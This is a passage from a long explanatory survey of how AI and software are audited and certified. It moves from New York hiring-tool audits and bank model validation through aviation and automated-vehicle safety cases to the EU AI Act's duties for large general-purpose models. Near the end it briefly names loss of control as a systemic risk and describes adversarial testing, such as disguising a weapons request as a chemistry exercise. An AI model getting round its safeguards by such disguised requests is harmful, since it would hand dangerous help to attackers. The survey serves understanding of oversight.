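New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, requires a specific statistic. An employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion only if an independent auditor has completed a *bias audit* of it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor must not have been involved in developing or using the tool, and must have no financial interest in the employer or vendor apart from the audit fee.

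For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor calculates the selection rate of each group, which is the share of its members whom the tool puts forward. The *impact ratio* is that rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. Suppose tool A from the earlier example screens 1,000 applicants, of whom 500 are men and 500 are women, and shortlists 120 men and 80 women:

- selection rate for men: 120 / 500 = 24%
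- selection rate for women: 80 / 500 = 16%
- impact ratio for women: 16 / 24 ≈ 0.67

For a tool that gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The audit covers sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the employer can publish its ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool without violating that law. Lawmakers could easily have used the "four-fifths rule", which four federal agencies adopted in 1978 and which treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Other discrimination laws still apply in New York, and the published ratio could help a rejected applicant bring a claim.

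Sampling error is one reason not to treat 0.8 as a pass mark. For the 1,000 applicants above, the 95% confidence interval for the impact ratio runs from about 0.52 to 0.86, so the data are compatible both with a tool that satisfies the four-fifths rule and with one that falls far short. With 10,000 applicants and the same selection rates, the interval would run from about 0.61 to 0.72, entirely below 0.8. New York's rules do not require the auditor to publish an interval, so readers must calculate it themselves to tell these cases apart.

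More fundamentally, the ratio does not measure whether the tool makes good decisions. A program that shortlisted applicants by lottery would score close to 1 for every group in a large enough sample. Tool A could also reject most suitable applicants with career breaks and still have an impact ratio of 1 for women, if it shortlisted enough unsuitable women with unbroken careers. A miss rate for each group would reveal this, but calculating one requires judging who was suitable, and employers rarely learn how the people they rejected would have done. Selection rates are practical for an audit because they need only the tool's decisions and the applicants' demographic details.

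Audits can still put pressure on employers if they are published. For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have been breaking the law, because the city's rules cover only tools that largely determine a decision or outweigh the other criteria. Each employer judges whether its own tool does so, and one whose audit turned out badly has a reason to decide that the law does not apply. An outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided that the law does not apply, or is ignoring it.

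The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it ineffective. The city's consumer and worker protection department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years, probably because applicants seldom know that a tool rejected them. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls about such tools to the city's helpline never reached the department.

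### Bank models: checking predictions against outcomes

Banks use models to predict which borrowers will default, how much a portfolio could lose and which payments are fraudulent. Banks can check their models more easily than employers can check hiring tools, because most of these predictions eventually prove right or wrong.

The guidance now in force is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with two other US bank regulators. It replaced guidance from 2011. The regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it describes three main parts of *validation*, the evaluation of whether a model performs as expected:

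- *Conceptual soundness* concerns the model's design, including its assumptions and data and the tests run during development.
- *Outcomes analysis* compares the model's outputs with what actually happened.
- *Ongoing monitoring* checks whether the model still works as customers, products and markets change.

*Back-testing* is a form of outcomes analysis that compares past predictions with later results. Suppose a bank's model predicts that 2% of 10,000 borrowers will default within a year, but 260 do, instead of the expected 200. If defaults were independent, the standard deviation would be √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14, so the result would be more than four standard deviations too high and the bank could reject the model with great confidence.

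But defaults are not independent, because a recession puts many borrowers out of work at once. The extra 60 might reflect a bad year that the model was never meant to forecast. The validator could check whether the model still ranked borrowers correctly, with most defaults among those it rated risky, and test it on other years. As in hiring, the data are also incomplete, because the bank observes repayments only on loans it made and cannot tell whether the model turned down people who would have repaid.

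The guidance leaves the numbers to the bank, referring only to the bank's "established performance thresholds", and notes that a large or persistent deviation may call for adjusting or rebuilding the model. It says more about who should do the checking. Sound practice includes *effective challenge*, meaning critical analysis by people with enough expertise to find faults, enough independence to stay objective and enough influence to get changes made. Influence matters because a validator who finds the 260 defaults achieves little if the head of lending can ignore the report.

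The people who review a model can be the bank's own employees. The Federal Reserve considers the rigour of a review more important than where the reviewers work in the organisation. This lets banks avoid creating a separate department that reviews models only as a formality, but it also makes independence harder for an examiner to verify. Validation should generally come before a model's first use, although a bank with an urgent need may use the model first and put limits on it until it is validated. When a bank buys a model whose code and data are secret, it should still seek to understand the design and monitor the results.

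The document contains no enforceable standards, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it, though regulators can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law that result from poor model management. Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm, describes the revision as a shift towards more flexible principles. One of the issuing regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), also withdrew its handbook on model risk and a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026). Examiners therefore have less detailed material to hold a bank to.

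A much older rule for bank models does contain a pass mark. Banks with large trading operations estimate a daily loss that they should exceed on only one day in a hundred. In 1996 the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, told these banks to count the days on which their losses exceeded the estimate over 250 trading days. A correct model would average 2.5 such days. Up to four had no consequence, five to nine usually meant that the bank had to hold more capital, and ten or more created a presumption that the model was faulty.

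The same calculation as for a clean run, again assuming independent days, gives a correct model about an 11% chance of five or more bad days and a 0.03% chance of ten or more. The test is less good at catching bad models. A model that underestimates risk, so that losses exceed its estimate on 2% of days, still has about a 44% chance of four or fewer bad days. The Committee accepted this weakness to get a simple test that supervisors could apply to every bank, with a penalty that rose with the number of bad days.

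### Generative AI in banks

The April guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing. The regulators planned to ask for information on how banks use such systems, and in November the OCC (2026) published a framework for its own examiners. The framework uses "super intelligence" for what the OCC previously called artificial intelligence, including quite simple systems.

The OCC's framework bases the strictness of controls on what could go wrong, not on technical sophistication. A simple program that can start payments may need more control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. How rigorous, frequent and independent testing should be depends on how much the use matters. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could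 cause serious harm.

Rare errors are difficult to test for. By the rule of three, a bank would need about 30 million payments without a disastrous error to bound the rate of such errors at one in ten million. An agent handling a million payments a month would take two and a half years to reach that number, and it would probably change several times in that period. The framework's emphasis on limiting what an agent can do and being able to suspend it therefore makes sense, because those measures reduce the damage from failures that testing is unlikely to find. Like the April guidance, the framework creates no enforceable requirements.

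### Certifying a maximum failure probability

No public authority in these sectors sets a maximum failure rate for AI and requires a developer to prove that its system stays below it. Levy and Perl propose such a requirement. Their procedure, introduced earlier with the braking example, requires calculating the failure rate, for which they recommend two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA. Both need only a network's outputs, so a regulator could use them without seeing the weights.

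RoMA starts with one input, such as a photograph of a pedestrian that the network classifies correctly. It makes many slightly altered copies, for instance with added glare, and records the network's confidence in the most likely wrong answer for each copy. It then checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and rescales them if they do not. If the scores fit, RoMA uses the curve to calculate how often an alteration would raise the wrong answer's score above a chosen threshold. gRoMA repeats this for a random sample of photographs, averages the results and uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error of the average.

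RoMA uses a normal curve to estimate the probability of failures even when none occur in testing. Suppose the network's confidence in a wrong answer averages 0.20 across 1,000 altered copies, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the network errs when that confidence exceeds 0.50. That threshold is six standard deviations above the average, so the estimated chance of exceeding it is about one in a billion.

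The calculation is accurate only if the curve is accurate at its far end, where there are no data. If one alteration in 100,000 made the network fail for some unrelated reason, the true failure rate would be 10,000 times the estimate. A test of 1,000 copies would still have about a 99% chance of including no such alteration, and the scores could look normal.

The evidence for RoMA's accuracy does not cover probabilities this small. Levy and Perl report that it came within 1% of exact calculations on aviation networks of about 300 neurons, in under 16 minutes instead of hours. On language models given text with random typing errors, the scores often failed the normality check, but the estimates were still close, at 94.44% and 93.94% against true values of 94.61% and 93.84%. An error of 0.17 percentage points hardly matters for a model that is right about 94% of the time, but it is more than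 a million times larger than a limit of one in a billion.

gRoMA's final step creates a different difficulty. Levy and Perl suggest using Hoeffding's inequality to work out in advance how many samples a developer needs to certify a rate of one in a billion with 99% confidence. They do not give the number. Even if every photograph in the sample had an estimated failure rate of zero, the one-sided inequality would require about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ photographs, or more than two billion billion. They acknowledge that the inequality is conservative and could lead developers to abandon systems that are safe enough. At this limit, it would rule out every system.

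The units do not match either. The proposed limit is per hour of driving, while the tools measure the share of altered images that the network gets wrong. Converting between them requires assumptions about how many images the car processes in an hour and how many consecutive mistakes cause a crash.

To divide the limit among different conditions, Levy and Perl weight the failure probability in each one by how often it occurs and add up the results. With a more modest limit of 1 in 1,000, the budget might look like this:

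| Condition | Share of driving | Permitted failure rate in that condition | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | 100% | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| Glare | 5% | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| Scratched lens | 1% | 2% | 0.02% |
| Total | | | 0.10% |

Setting a separate failure limit for each condition is useful because developers can see which weakness to fix, and the public can see how much failure the authority accepts in glare, for example. Separate limits can be misleading when conditions coincide, since glare on a scratched lens may cause far more failures than either alone.

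A more serious gap is that gRoMA examines only images that the network classifies correctly before any alteration. SMIRK, with its safety cage, missed 3.2% of pedestrians outright, and gRoMA would exclude those images from its calculation. The certificate would show that the network's correct answers are stable, but not that it seldom misses a pedestrian. An authority would also need to set a limit on errors on unaltered images.

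If the scores do not fit the bell curve, a developer can choose a related type of alteration whose scores do, such as replacing words with similar ones instead of adding typing errors. Levy and Perl would require the certificate to flag the conditions it leaves out. For a chatbot, the omitted condition could be the one that matters most, because users will still make typing errors. The method also does not cover deliberate attacks or fairness between groups.

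These problems concern the tools and the choice of one in a billion, and the division of labour could work without them. An authority could limit a hiring tool's miss rate to 25% in every group, specify how to sample the applicants, and require the exact upper bound on the miss rate to be within the limit. A few hundred suitable applicants per group would often be enough. Agreeing on the 25% limit and on who counts as suitable would be the hard part.

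### ISO/IEC 24029-3

Work began in August 2023 on ISO/IEC 24029-3, an international standard for testing the robustness of neural networks with statistical methods. DIN's project page *Artificial intelligence (AI)* lists it as a draft.

The draft, which the Greek standards body ELOT has published online, requires developers to specify the intended conditions of use and the disturbances the network should withstand. They must test the network against these disturbances separately where possible and in meaningful combinations, which would cover glare on a scratched lens. After deployment, they must regularly collect representative data and check the network against the same thresholds. The draft also warns that statistical methods are "not sound", meaning that they can find counterexamples but cannot guarantee that none exist.

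Under the draft, developers must set a threshold before the assessment and justify it, taking into account the task, the context and good practice, but the draft gives no figure. A developer that set no threshold at the outset may choose one during development, after measuring baseline performance, which makes it easier to pick a threshold the network already meets.

One permitted method compares a network's performance under normal and disturbed conditions and accepts the network if the drop is small enough. This can favour the worse of two networks. A network that finds 60% of pedestrians in clear weather and 59% in fog drops by one percentage point, while one that finds 98% in clear weather and 90% in fog drops by eight, although the second is much better in both conditions. Developers would have to set a separate requirement for overall accuracy to avoid choosing the worse network.

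Another method measures how often the network fails a particular test, such as whether a CV-screening tool keeps the same decision after someone adds a spelling mistake. The tool is considered robust if its measured failure rate is below the threshold. With a threshold of 2%, a tool that changed its decision on 1 of 100 CVs would pass, although the 95% upper bound on its true failure rate is about 4.7%.

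## Proof and safety cases: aircraft and automated vehicles

None of the rules covered so far requires a guarantee that an AI system will never fail in a given way. Aviation law is the most likely to require one, because a single failure can kill hundreds of people and an authority examines the evidence before an aircraft type enters service. It has one nearly absolute design rule, but for software the authorities mostly accept records of a disciplined process. The newest rules for automated vehicles rely heavily on a safety case.

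### One catastrophic failure in a billion hours

A binding US regulation for airliners, 14 CFR 25.1309, requires more severe failures to be less likely. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, explains how manufacturers can comply. A failure is *catastrophic* if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. It must be "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects it to happen in the entire operating life of all aircraft of that type. The limit per flight hour is about one in a billion for catastrophic failures, one in 10 million for hazardous failures, such as those that kill a small number of passengers, and one in 100,000 for major ones.

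Manufacturers get such small numbers by calculation. Suppose a flight control computer fails once in 100,000 hours and a second one can take over. If the two fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in 10 billion. If they share a power supply that fails once in a million hours, the true risk is about 10,000 times higher.

The regulation therefore adds a rule that no single failure may be catastrophic, which comes close to a deterministic guarantee. The manufacturer must assume that any one valve, wire or computer will fail, however unlikely that is, and show that the aircraft survives. Multiple failures count as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. The FAA allows narrow exceptions, such as when the physics makes a failure wholly implausible. It also generally considers a numerical analysis insufficient on its own, because the inputs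 and methods are uncertain.

Whether a design is allowed can depend on how the manufacturer classifies a failure. Boeing's 737 MAX had software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing did not classify a false activation as catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and counteract it within seconds. The rule on single failures therefore did not prohibit the design. Faulty sensor readings then contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. Congress changed the law in 2020, and the FAA's current guidance puts more emphasis on documenting failure modes and how quickly pilots respond to them.

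Testing alone could never confirm the one-in-a-billion target, because the zero-failure formula from the previous section requires about 3 billion failure-free hours. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years to log those hours, and any significant change to the software would restart the count.

Fixing bugs during testing does not shorten the test enough. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, used data from an experiment that tracked a program's failure rate as six bugs were removed. Extending the trend, they estimated that the program would reach a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight only after 23 bugs had been removed, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The match with the earlier figure is a coincidence. Redundancy does not help as it does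 with hardware, because two copies of a program contain the same bugs. Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can safely assume separately written versions fail independently either.

### How aviation approves ordinary software

Under DO-178C, a 2011 industry standard that both US and European authorities accept, the developer shows that it searched for errors as thoroughly as their possible consequences warrant. The standard does not assign a failure rate to software. It sets objectives for planning, requirements, coding, testing and record-keeping, and the number of objectives rises with the software's level, which reflects how serious a failure could be.

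| Level | Worst effect of an error | Objectives | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition, shown to change the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every decision, with both outcomes |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set share of the code |

Suppose an aircraft's ground spoilers, panels that press it onto the runway after landing, may deploy only if the pilot has armed them and at least one main wheel is on the ground. *Requirements tracing* means linking this requirement to more detailed requirements, to the lines of code that implement them and to the tests that check them. An inspector can follow the links forwards to find a requirement that nobody implemented, or backwards to find code that doesn't implement any requirement.

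*Structural coverage* measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. The spoiler decision has three conditions: armed, left wheel down and right wheel down. One test in which the spoilers deploy is enough to run every statement. Level B also needs a test in which they stay in. At level A, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome while the other two stay the same, which takes four of the eight possible combinations:

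- armed, left wheel only: deploy
- not armed, left wheel only: stay in
- armed, neither wheel: stay in
- armed, right wheel only: deploy

If a programmer had written "left and right" instead of "left or right", the first test would expose the mistake. But coverage cannot reveal a bad requirement. For example, the 737 MAX software did what Boeing had specified.

DO-178C does not require formal proof at any level, so developers can rely on process records and tests even for software whose failure could destroy an airliner. A supplement called DO-333 lets them replace some reviews and tests with proofs. They must justify the proof's assumptions and their claim that the method never reports a property as true when it is false, and they must still run some tests on the aircraft's actual computer. For some of the A380's software, Airbus used proofs instead of unit tests, which check small pieces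 of code separately.

Developers may choose proof more often now that it costs much less. In October 2026, as described earlier, Anthropic announced machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 software libraries. The proofs cover ordinary code, not the behaviour of Claude, the model that wrote them. A similar proof for the program that runs a neural network could show that the program never reads outside its allotted memory, but the proof would still be valid if the network steered an aircraft towards others.

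### Why neural networks do not fit

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for aircraft and avionics manufacturers, explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* why these methods work badly for learned components. Structural coverage becomes meaningless because a neural network runs the same multiplications and additions on every input, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage. A developer could satisfy the measure with one picture of an empty runway, without testing the network on an occupied one.

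Tracing also fails, because nobody can identify the weights that implement "recognise an aircraft on the runway" the way a programmer can point to the line of code that checks whether the spoilers are armed. The network's intended behaviour comes partly from its training data, so an inspector who wants to know why it misses small aircraft may have to look for missing pictures instead of a faulty line.

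### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA, proposes to close this gap with *learning assurance*. Like ordinary development assurance, it consists of planned and systematic actions to find and correct errors, but it extends them to the data and the training. EASA's concept paper of March 2024 asks developers for evidence on each step:

- The training, validation and test data represent the intended conditions of use, and the test data share no examples with the other two sets.
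- The trained model performs well enough on the test data and tolerates small disturbances such as sensor noise.
- It also copes with adverse conditions such as snow and fog, with inputs unlike its training data, and with inputs designed to mislead it.
- The version on the aircraft's computer behaves like the trained version, even if engineers compressed or converted it.

Developers set and document the acceptable levels themselves, as under many of the rules covered earlier. EASA does not accept systems that keep learning in service. It also warns that correcting a model after a poor result may make the test data unusable for the next attempt. This addresses the problem of repeated attempts better than New York's hiring law or the FDA's general guidance does.

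The most ambitious request is for *generalisation bounds*, guarantees on how far performance in operation can fall below performance in training. One formula in the concept paper gives the following limit on the gap:

√((d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n)

Here n is the number of training examples, 1 − δ is the confidence level, and d measures how many different patterns that type of model could fit. With d at 100,000, which is modest for a neural network, and a million training examples, the gap could be as large as 55 percentage points. Lowering that maximum to one point would take about 12 billion examples. EASA recognises that such bounds are often too loose to use and lets developers calculate one from a large separate test set instead. The result is a statistical bound of the kind covered in the previous section, and it depends on how well the test set represents real flights.

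### Where the aviation proposals stand

As of early December 2026, most of this was still a proposal. In November 2025, EASA proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act. A second proposal is meant to connect them to existing aviation rules, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade article that quotes the agency. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft third edition of the concept paper and took comments until 12 August. The draft extends the paper to reinforcement learning and to operations with no human present.

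The industry standard is late as well. SAE International and EUROCAE, which publish many of aviation's technical standards, are jointly drafting ED-324, known in the United States as ARP6983. In August 2025, they aimed to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE's web page for the committee, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026, and lists supporting information and worked use cases as planned for June 2027. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), which describes a chip design for running neural networks, expects regulators to recognise the standard as a means of compliance.

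Even then, the standard will cover only the less critical uses. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the first edition is limited to levels C and D because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B. EASA also intends to reject learned components at levels A and B at first. A developer whose network could cause a catastrophic failure therefore has no agreed standard to follow.

The FAA has started with individual applications. Its first example was a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. A mistake would have minor consequences, which put the network at level D. Collins described the network's design, intended conditions of use, training data and test results, and agreed with the FAA on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules. The FAA did not relax its requirements because the network was a small part of a larger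 system.

The FAA also objects that ED-324 focuses on the development process instead of the finished model. The agency wants developers to set requirements for properties such as the model's expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in input and the completeness of its data, and to show that the deployed system meets them. This objection has force because an inspector who doubts the records for ordinary software can read the code, but would learn almost nothing from reading a network's weights. Good process records are therefore weaker evidence for a network than for a conventional program, and direct measurements of the model matter more.

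### What researchers proved about ACAS Xu

The best-known proofs about a neural network in aviation concern ACAS Xu, a system that helps drones avoid other aircraft. Its designers first stored the best advice for each situation in a table, but the table needed more than two gigabytes, too much for many aircraft computers. Researchers then trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in under three megabytes. Each network takes five numbers (the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft) and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong left or right turn.

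In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University used a program called Reluplex to check ten properties of these networks. One was that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. They defined that situation with numerical ranges, including a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet and a direction within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead. Reluplex proved the property for all 42 networks they checked. For some other properties it found counterexamples, which were specific situations that engineers could investigate.

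This proof covers every combination of values in those ranges, which no finite set of tests could do. It was possible because ACAS Xu's inputs are physical quantities, so an engineer can write down "straight ahead and approaching", and because the original table defined good advice. A camera network has neither advantage, for the reasons given earlier about pedestrians and pixels. The proof covers only single pieces of advice, whereas a collision depends on a sequence of them, on how the drone responds and on errors in its sensors.

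Verification programs have grown far more powerful since then. The largest network in the 2025 verification competition had roughly 10,000 times as many weights as an ACAS Xu network, which has about 13,000. But for networks that large, researchers mostly try to prove only local robustness. The ACAS Xu result covers a whole class of dangerous situations, and proving a similar result still requires that someone can define such a class in terms of the network's inputs. EASA's concept paper likewise calls formal methods promising for testing robustness but "limited to local evaluations".

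ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard published in 2023, describes how to use formal methods to assess a neural network's robustness. It covers properties such as stability, which means that the output stays the same throughout a defined set of inputs, and reachability, which concerns whether a system that acts repeatedly can end up in a forbidden state. The standard does not require developers to use proof, and those who do must still decide which property to prove and for which inputs.

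### Rules for automated vehicles

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two texts with similar content. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale, as EU states do. The Global Technical Regulation also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, but it has no effect there until the government puts it into national rules.

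GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an entry in a database of vehicle regulations, summarises what the Global Technical Regulation requires of manufacturers. A manufacturer must run a *safety management system*, with documented policies and reviews like those ISO/IEC 42001 requires for AI, but directed at safety. It must test the driving system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and present a safety case showing that the vehicle can handle the whole driving task. Once its vehicles are in use, it must monitor them and report on them.

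These demands set few fixed limits. A co-chair of the working group told the forum in March that the drafts rely more on the management system, the safety case and in-service reporting than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to a meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, also notes that there is no single performance metric. A fixed set of tests would be easier to enforce, but a manufacturer could tune its vehicle to pass them. No list of tests could cover every street either, and the IIHS tests with reflective clothing showed that one missing case can matter a great deal.

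Simulation lets manufacturers try millions of situations, but only those the simulator can represent. A June 2026 amendment, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would require the manufacturer to document the scope and identify the limitations of each set of simulation tools. For SMIRK, the simulated braking system, those limitations would include that its scenes contained few kinds of non-pedestrian object.

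The EU had already adopted its own rules for fully automated vehicles in 2022. They too combine an audit of the management system, a review of the manufacturer's safety documentation, tests and in-service reporting. They also include an indicative overall limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation, based on accident data for existing vehicles, but manufacturers may justify safety by another measure.

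One death in 10 million hours is a hundred times looser than aviation's target for catastrophic failures, but it is still hard to confirm. By the same zero-failure formula, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours without a death, which would take a fleet of 1,000 vehicles, each driving ten hours a day, more than eight years. Manufacturers therefore cannot show by road testing before sale that they meet the target, and in-service reports are the first real check on it. The motoring federation FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) similarly calls the UN rules a beginning and not a "definitive validation" of the technology.

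UL 4600, a voluntary American standard first published in 2020, gives the most detailed instructions on the safety case. It lists topics the case must address, such as unusual road users, worn sensors and mistakes in maintenance, and requires an independent assessment. It also requires *safety performance indicators*, measurements that would show if a claim in the case stopped being true. It sets no pass mark for road tests. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the committee behind ED-324 drew on UL 4600 and on AMLAS, the method SMIRK's developers followed.

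### A small safety case

Suppose a company wants to run a driverless shuttle at up to 20 km/h on a short route through a university campus. Its main claim is that the shuttle is acceptably safe for pedestrians on that route, in daylight and without rain. Four smaller claims support this one.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The shuttle can stop for a pedestrian 12 metres ahead | It travels 2.8 metres before the brakes act and 3.9 metres while braking, which is under 7 metres in all | Brake tests on the campus road |
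| It detects pedestrians at 12 metres | A camera and a laser scanner both look for them, and either can trigger the brakes | 3,000 independent test encounters, with no pedestrian missed by both |
| It drives only in the conditions tested | The software blocks driving in darkness or rain | A proof about the blocking code, and tests of the light and rain sensors |
| The company will notice if a claim stops being true | Near misses occur before most collisions | Weekly reviews of near misses and hard braking |

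A reviewer can now challenge each line. The 3,000 encounters give an upper bound of about 0.1% on the share of pedestrians missed. If the shuttle meets 200 pedestrians a day, the tests cannot rule out an average of one miss every five days. The company needs far more tests, or a good argument that whatever blinds the camera is unlikely to blind the scanner.

Another reviewer might ask about wet autumn leaves, which may still cover the road when the rain has stopped and the rain sensor lets the shuttle start again. If the leaves cut the braking deceleration from 4 to 1.5 metres per second squared, the shuttle needs about 13 metres to stop. It would hit a pedestrian 12 metres ahead at about 6 km/h. The brake tests are accurate, the proof is valid and the sensor works as designed, but the safety case fails because the company assumed that no rain meant a dry road. This mistake is fairly easy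 to see when the case is written out as a chain of claims, but could easily go unnoticed in a folder of separate test reports.

### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that safety cases encourage *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. An engineer who has to argue that the shuttle is safe will collect successful brake tests, but is less likely to think of braking on wet leaves than an engineer who has to find out how the shuttle could kill someone. Leveson wants engineers to try to show that a system is unsafe.

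The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had finished a safety case for it about a year earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for some 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and the case misjudged the fire risk that probably caused the crash.

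Defenders of safety cases reply that the Nimrod's was a bad one. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, have people who know the aircraft write them, and rename them "risk cases" to direct attention to what could go wrong. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who research assurance methods, have developers write *defeaters* into the case. A defeater is a specific reason why a claim might be false, such as "the road can be slippery when it is not raining". The developer must answer each one with evidence or openly accept the doubt, and a reviewer can add more defeaters.

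Confirmation bias also affects testing and auditing. A tester who expects a system to pass can choose easy tests, and an auditor who expects good records may sample the tidiest department. A safety case at least lets people who do not share those expectations examine the reasoning, but this helps only if they read it and can stop the product from going on sale. A company could fill its case with defeaters it already knows how to answer, so the most useful ones will probably come from outsiders.

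A regulator also cannot rely on a confidence score to tell good safety cases from bad ones. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined a dozen proposed methods for calculating confidence in a safety argument and found that each could give implausible results. For the shuttle, strong brake tests could produce a high overall score even if the case had no claim about wet leaves, because the formula includes only the claims that somebody has written down.

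## EU evidence duties for the largest general-purpose models

Customers use the same *general-purpose AI model*, such as the language model behind a chatbot, to write software, summarise contracts and ask about their health. Its developer therefore cannot limit the safety case to narrow conditions, as the shuttle company could with one campus route in daylight and dry weather. The EU AI Act has separate rules for these models. Providers of the most powerful ones must assess large-scale dangers, including the danger that people lose control of the model. These rules come closer than any other EU rules to requiring evidence of alignment.

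### Which models pose systemic risk

Under the Act, a *systemic risk* is a risk of large-scale harm that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Because capabilities are hard to compare, the Act uses the amount of computation used in training as a stand-in. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication). A chip that performs a million billion operations per second would take more than 300 years to reach that total, so developers train such models on thousands of chips at once.

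The ordinary duties for general-purpose models start at about 10²³ operations, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki. The Commission can designate a model below the 10²⁵ threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model poses no systemic risk.

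The experts who led the drafting of the safety rules in the EU's Code of Practice assumed that 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. But in July 2025 they warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to consider raising it or adding criteria based on capabilities.

### What Articles 53 and 55 require

Article 53 requires all providers of general-purpose models to document how they trained and tested the model, give information to companies that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. These duties make providers describe the model, but don't require it to reach any level of performance.

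According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. The evaluation must follow "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" and include documented *adversarial testing*, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, for example by disguising a request for help with a weapon as a chemistry exercise.

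This wording suggests more standardisation than exists. As of October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested harmonised standards for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service keeps up to date. The Commission refers providers to the Code of Practice instead, but following the Code does not give them a presumption of conformity, which only harmonised standards can provide.

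### The Code of Practice and its signatories

The Code, published in July 2025, is voluntary and has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta announced that it would not sign.

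A provider that does not sign the Code has the same legal duties and must show by other adequate means that it meets them. The Commission has suggested that such providers compare their own measures with those in the Code and explain the gaps. They can expect more questions than signatories, because the Commission knows less about how they work. CSET concludes that signatories have less administrative work and more legal certainty than providers that prove compliance in other ways.

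### From risk scenario to test

Suppose a company has signed the Code and wants to sell its model in Europe. The model can operate a computer by itself and work on a software task for days. The *Safety & Security Chapter*, available online from the Future of Life Institute, sets out what the company has committed to do.

It first needs a *safety framework*, a document stating which risks it tests for, at what thresholds, and what it does when a model reaches one. It must have approved the framework at least two weeks before the model goes on sale. The company then identifies the model's systemic risks. Four are compulsory for every signatory:

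- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control
- large-scale cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The company must also look for other risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights, and write scenarios for each risk it identifies. In a cyberattack scenario, for example, criminals might use the model to break into a hospital's network and lock its patient records. *Risk modelling* breaks this scenario into steps. The criminals have to find a weakness, get in, reach the server with the records and encrypt them before anyone notices. The company also collects evidence that doesn't depend on its own model, such as data on past attacks.

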